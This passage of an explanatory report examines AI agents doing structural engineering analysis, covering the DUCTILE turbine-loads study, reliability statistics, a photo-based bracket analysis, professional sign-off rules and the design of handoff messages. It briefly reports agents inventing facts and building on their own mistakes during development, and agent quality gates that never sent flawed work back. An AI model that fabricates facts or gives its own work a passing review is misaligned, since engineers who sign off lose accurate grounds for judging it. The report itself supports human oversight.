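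The experiment can't show which style is safer or faster. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues didn't measure how long the engineers took or how confident they were, and neither engineer did the task without the agent. The team therefore can't say whether the agent saved time or prevented mistakes. They propose a larger study comparing the same engineers with and without an agent.

### When the agent returns control

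The language model decides when to end its turn. It may stop because it can answer without using a tool, lacks critical information, has finished the task, or can't reasonably get around an obstacle, such as a missing permission. The engineer can also interrupt it, since its steps appear on the screen as it works.

The version of the paper published in July 2026 includes a test that wasn't in the March preprint. The team told the agent to stop and alert the engineer if the inputs didn't match the written procedure. Given the same four changes, the agent found them all and stopped before running the loads tool in all ten runs.

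The agent adapted to the changes under one instruction and stopped under another, so the wording of the request determined whether a person saw them before the calculation. A company could set different rules for different changes. Converting a file format might need only a note to the engineer, while a new correction factor changes the method and should probably need approval. The team doesn't report testing the instruction to stop on a delivery that matched the procedure, so the agent may also stop when it doesn't need to.

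When the agent returns its work, the engineer has to judge whether the results make physical sense, the method is appropriate and the output meets certification requirements. The system stores the generated scripts, the tool calls and their output alongside the results to support this review.

### Ten passes out of ten

The acceptance criteria for the runs without an engineer changed between the two versions of the paper. In the preprint, Pradas-Gómez and colleagues tested only the preparation of the loads. A run passed if a language model judged that the agent's script had handled all four changes correctly and if a check in ordinary code showed that the final loads matched a reference. An expert at the company had checked this reference, which was the output from the first engineer's session.

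In the published version, the agent also had to build the finite element model from the existing mesh and run the solver through a mock connection to the company's computing cluster. The expert defined the correct answer and checked the full log and results of each run by hand. All ten runs passed in both versions.

The language model acting as a judge agreed with the expert on every run. But every run was correct, so this agreement doesn't show that the judge could detect a bad one.

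The agent was less reliable during development. It fetched the wrong document because a tool had an incorrect description. Two company documents also specified different settings for the computing cluster. The agent invented facts and built on its own mistakes. The team corrected the setup and moved to larger models, from Claude Haiku to Sonnet and then Opus. They also had to add steps that experienced engineers knew but the written procedure left out. The ten successful runs were therefore on a task the team had already used to improve the system. The team has a stake in the result, as GKN employs the first author and partly funded the research.

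### How much ten passes prove

An agent with a success rate of p has a Pass^k of pᵏ. The lowest success rate that k passes in a row support with 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/k).

For ten runs, p = 0.05^(1/10) = 0.74. If an agent passes all ten, engineers can therefore be 95% confident only that it succeeds at least 74% of the time. An agent that fails 10% of the time on average would still have a 35% chance of passing all ten. The Wilson method used for the GEOS results gives a similar lower limit of 72%.

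Pradas-Gómez and colleagues compare these limits with strength standards for aerospace metals. A "B-basis" strength is one that at least 90% of the material exceeds, with 95% confidence, and for an "A-basis" strength the share is 99%.

| Consecutive passes | Success rate shown with 95% confidence | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | At least 37% | The team's recommendation during development |
| 10 | At least 74% | The team's minimum for deployment |
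| 29 | At least 90% | B-basis |
| 299 | At least 99% | A-basis |

These figures assume that no run fails. If one does, it takes 46 runs instead of 29 to show a success rate of at least 90%. The team advises more than ten runs for critical tasks or agents with more autonomy, but even a cautious user might not expect that an agent that meets the minimum for deployment could still fail one run in four.

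Repeating the same task also leaves much of the uncertainty unresolved. Every run used one delivery with the same four changes, so the team would still learn little from 299 passes about a fifth kind of change. They expect a proper evaluation to need hundreds of scenarios. With 200 scenarios and ten runs of each, there would be 2,000 runs to check. The team would use a language model to check them, although they acknowledge that nobody has shown it to be a valid judge of such engineering work.

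The task also excluded creating geometry, generating a mesh and interpreting plots. It followed a fixed sequence, and the final documents didn't contradict one another. The team expects contradictory documents, which are common in real companies, to make the agent less reliable.

### A structural report from a photograph

Wilke (2026), in *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, gave nine agents, all using Claude Opus 4.6, much more freedom. Their only input was a photograph of an L-shaped steel bracket held against a wall. They estimated the bracket's dimensions, guessed its material and load, built a mesh, ran seven analyses, tested a thicker design and wrote a report. This took 22 minutes and cost about $1. Wilke estimates that the same work would normally take two to four days.

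Wilke then measured the bracket. Five of the ten dimensions were outside the agents' own range of plus or minus 15%.

| Dimension | Agents' estimate | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Arm length | 125 mm | 150 mm |
| Thickness | 2.5 mm | 3.0 mm |
| Hole diameter | 5 mm | 6 mm |
| Position of the first hole | 25 mm | 12.5 mm |
| Position of the third hole | 100 mm | 119.5 mm |

The system had four quality gates, at which agents reviewed the mesh, its convergence, the agreement with hand calculations and the bracket's compliance with a design code. The agents never sent work back for correction. At two gates they gave only a conditional pass, with warnings for the engineer to resolve. At the last gate they found that the bracket was too weak, but this was a result of the analysis and didn't call for a correction. They had only the photograph and the estimates from it, so they couldn't discover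 that the actual bracket was longer and thicker than estimated.

The main conclusion survives these errors, partly by luck. For a load P spread along an arm of length L, width b and thickness t, the bending stress is

σ = 3PL / (bt²).

With a width of 25 mm and a load of 200 N, the estimated dimensions give a stress of 480 MPa and the measured ones give 400 MPa. Both are far above the report's limit of 133 MPa. The bracket's deflection depends on L³/t³, and the agents underestimated the length L and thickness t by the same proportion, so the errors cancel out. If they had got only the length wrong, the calculated stress would have been 333 MPa, an unsafe underestimate.

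An engineer could have found the dimension errors by measuring the bracket with a ruler, but one who reviewed only the stresses and deflections would have had little reason to do so. The load is harder to check because it depends on what someone will put on the shelf, which can't be determined by measuring the bracket. The agents assumed 200 N because the part looked like a shelf bracket.

Wilke leaves the engineer to check the geometry, material, mesh, supports and loads, decide whether the results are plausible, and personally certify the report. Wilke doesn't report how long this work takes, so the 22 minutes cover only a first draft.

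### What the person who signs must do

Professional bodies also hold the engineer responsible for the final result. According to Engineers Europe's *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (2026), engineers can't delegate their sign-off to a tool and should approve only work they understand well enough to justify. When AI influences design decisions or safety-critical parts, the note recommends formal verification, a clear link to the source data and assumptions, and independent review.

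Canadian regulators take a similar position. Under PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), engineers and geoscientists in Newfoundland and Labrador remain fully responsible for substantive professional practice. Engineers and Geoscientists BC, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Professional Work* (2025), asks professionals to consider whether they can still meet British Columbia's requirements for documented checks, direct supervision, record-keeping and independent review. In Alberta, APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) advises professionals not to use AI tools if they lack the training or experience to understand whether the results are valid. A newcomer who can't recognise wrong physics, like the researcher in the graphene project, would probably not meet that standard.

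North Carolina's licensing board is stricter in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). The engineer must oversee all data inputs and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. *DUCTILE* makes this easier because the agent's script and the company's tool can run without the agent. But rerunning the script would reproduce any mistakes in it, and the board also expects the engineer to understand the result.

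*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics case from the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), describes an experienced engineer who gives AI-generated plans a cursory review, seals them and sends them to a client. The client finds misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. NSPE's ethics board judged this conduct unethical. Under NSPE's definition, an engineer isn't in responsible charge of a design if they only review the documents after someone else has prepared them.

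Both GKN engineers were involved early enough to meet that definition, because even the one who delegated the work approved the plan first. Someone who first saw the bracket analysis as a finished report would not have met it. These North American rules don't apply to GKN's staff in Sweden, but they are a useful test of whether a review is substantial.

Under the EU regulation in *21.A.231 Scope*, published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), an approved design organisation must have an independent function that verifies its evidence of compliance. It must also specify how it ensures that work by partners and subcontractors is acceptable. Under British guidance in the UK CAA's *AMC 21.A.239(b) Design assurance system*, the verifier should be someone who didn't create the compliance data, and should sign to show that they have verified it.

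An engineer who directs an agent is arguably creating the data, so a different person would have to verify it. A second agent couldn't verify it, because the guidance calls for a person.

Guidance written for AI is less directly relevant. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues base their requirement for human oversight on a 2024 EASA concept paper on AI that assists people or makes decisions under their supervision. But EASA describes its first two concept papers as supporting AI for end users such as pilots and air traffic controllers. Applying the same principles in a design office is reasonable but goes beyond that purpose.

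### Rare mistakes and tired reviewers

Someone who is responsible for a result can still miss its mistakes. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted more than half of the wrong AI answers they saw, although experienced engineers might do better in their own field.

Experts can still be tempted to trust an agent. While developing *DUCTILE*, Pradas-Gómez and colleagues noticed they were more inclined to accept its output once a second agent had approved it. They would read the conclusion before examining how the agent had reached it. An automated reviewer can therefore weaken human review, even if it catches some errors.

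A more reliable agent can also be harder to supervise. Suppose an agent is right 99% of the time and an engineer reviews five results a day. The engineer will see a wrong result about once every 20 working days. People tend to miss a target more often when targets are rare, a known problem in airport security. Some screening systems therefore insert images of fake threats into luggage X-rays to keep staff alert. The team suggests planting errors in an agent's output for the same reason but hasn't tested the idea.

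Planted errors could also measure how well engineers review. The formula for the agent's success rate applies to people too, so an engineer who caught 20 planted errors out of 20 would have shown a detection rate of at least 86%. Collecting this evidence would take 80 working days if one result in 20 contained a planted error. The errors would need to resemble real ones, such as a missing factor of 1.04, and the harness would have to remove them before anyone used the results.

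Looking for planted errors would add to the reviewer's work, and Pradas-Gómez and colleagues already worry that supervision will become exhausting. They fear that agents will take over the small problems engineers enjoy solving, and that engineers will be left with a hollow supervisory job and less contact with colleagues. This concern comes from reports about software engineers. Both GKN engineers found the agent's actions easy to follow, but one session each can't show what months of supervision would be like.

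Companies may also use the time saved to take on more work. The team notes that earlier tools meant to speed up development often led to more complex products that took about as long to develop. If companies run more analyses without adding reviewers, each result will get less attention.

Engineers could also lose the skills they need to review the work. An agent can take over the details of file formats and software commands, but someone still has to know whether a result makes sense. The second engineer's approach may help, because that engineer learned about the task while supervising the agent. A company could require step-by-step supervision for new engineers and unfamiliar tasks, and let experienced engineers delegate routine ones. It would have to allow time for that supervision. The team thinks the greatest risk is that companies will stop investing in engineers' judgement.

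### What a handoff message should contain

In the stopping test, the agent returned a structured summary of the differences it had found. An engineer who has to approve finished work needs more information. The professional requirements and the mistakes in the bracket analysis suggest that a handoff message should include these items:

| Item | Example from the turbine task |
|---|---|
| The decision the engineer has to make | Approve the six load files for use in the analysis |
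| The original request and the exact sources | The manufacturer's delivery and the version of the written procedure |
| Every departure from the procedure | The agent converted the units and applied a factor of 1.04 |
| Assumptions, with the reason for each | "Right" means starboard, because the view is facing forward |
| Results traced back to their sources | One force followed from the delivery to the solver input |
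| Checks, including any that failed or didn't run | No one has compared the directions of the forces with a drawing |
| Everything needed to repeat the work | The script, the tool versions and the log |

A traced result lets the engineer check the work without reading the whole script. Suppose the delivery contains a force of 10,000 pounds-force in the x direction. The message should show the calculation

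10,000 × 4.448 × 1.04 ≈ 46,260 N

and where the result appears in the solver's input file. If the agent had forgotten to convert the units, the file would contain 10,400. If it had forgotten the correction factor, the file would contain 44,480. The engineer should also pick a few other values to trace, because an agent that chooses all the examples could miss the same mistake in each of them.

The message should list departures, assumptions and unresolved warnings before the agent's conclusion, so that the engineer sees the reasons for doubt first. It should be short and link to the complete log, which an auditor may need but a busy reviewer is unlikely to read in full. The agent should also use the message to ask the engineer for a specific reason if they reject the work.

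For the bracket, the first lines of the message should say that all the dimensions came from a photograph and that the agents had assumed the load. The engineer could then measure the bracket and ask what the shelf was for before reading the stress results.
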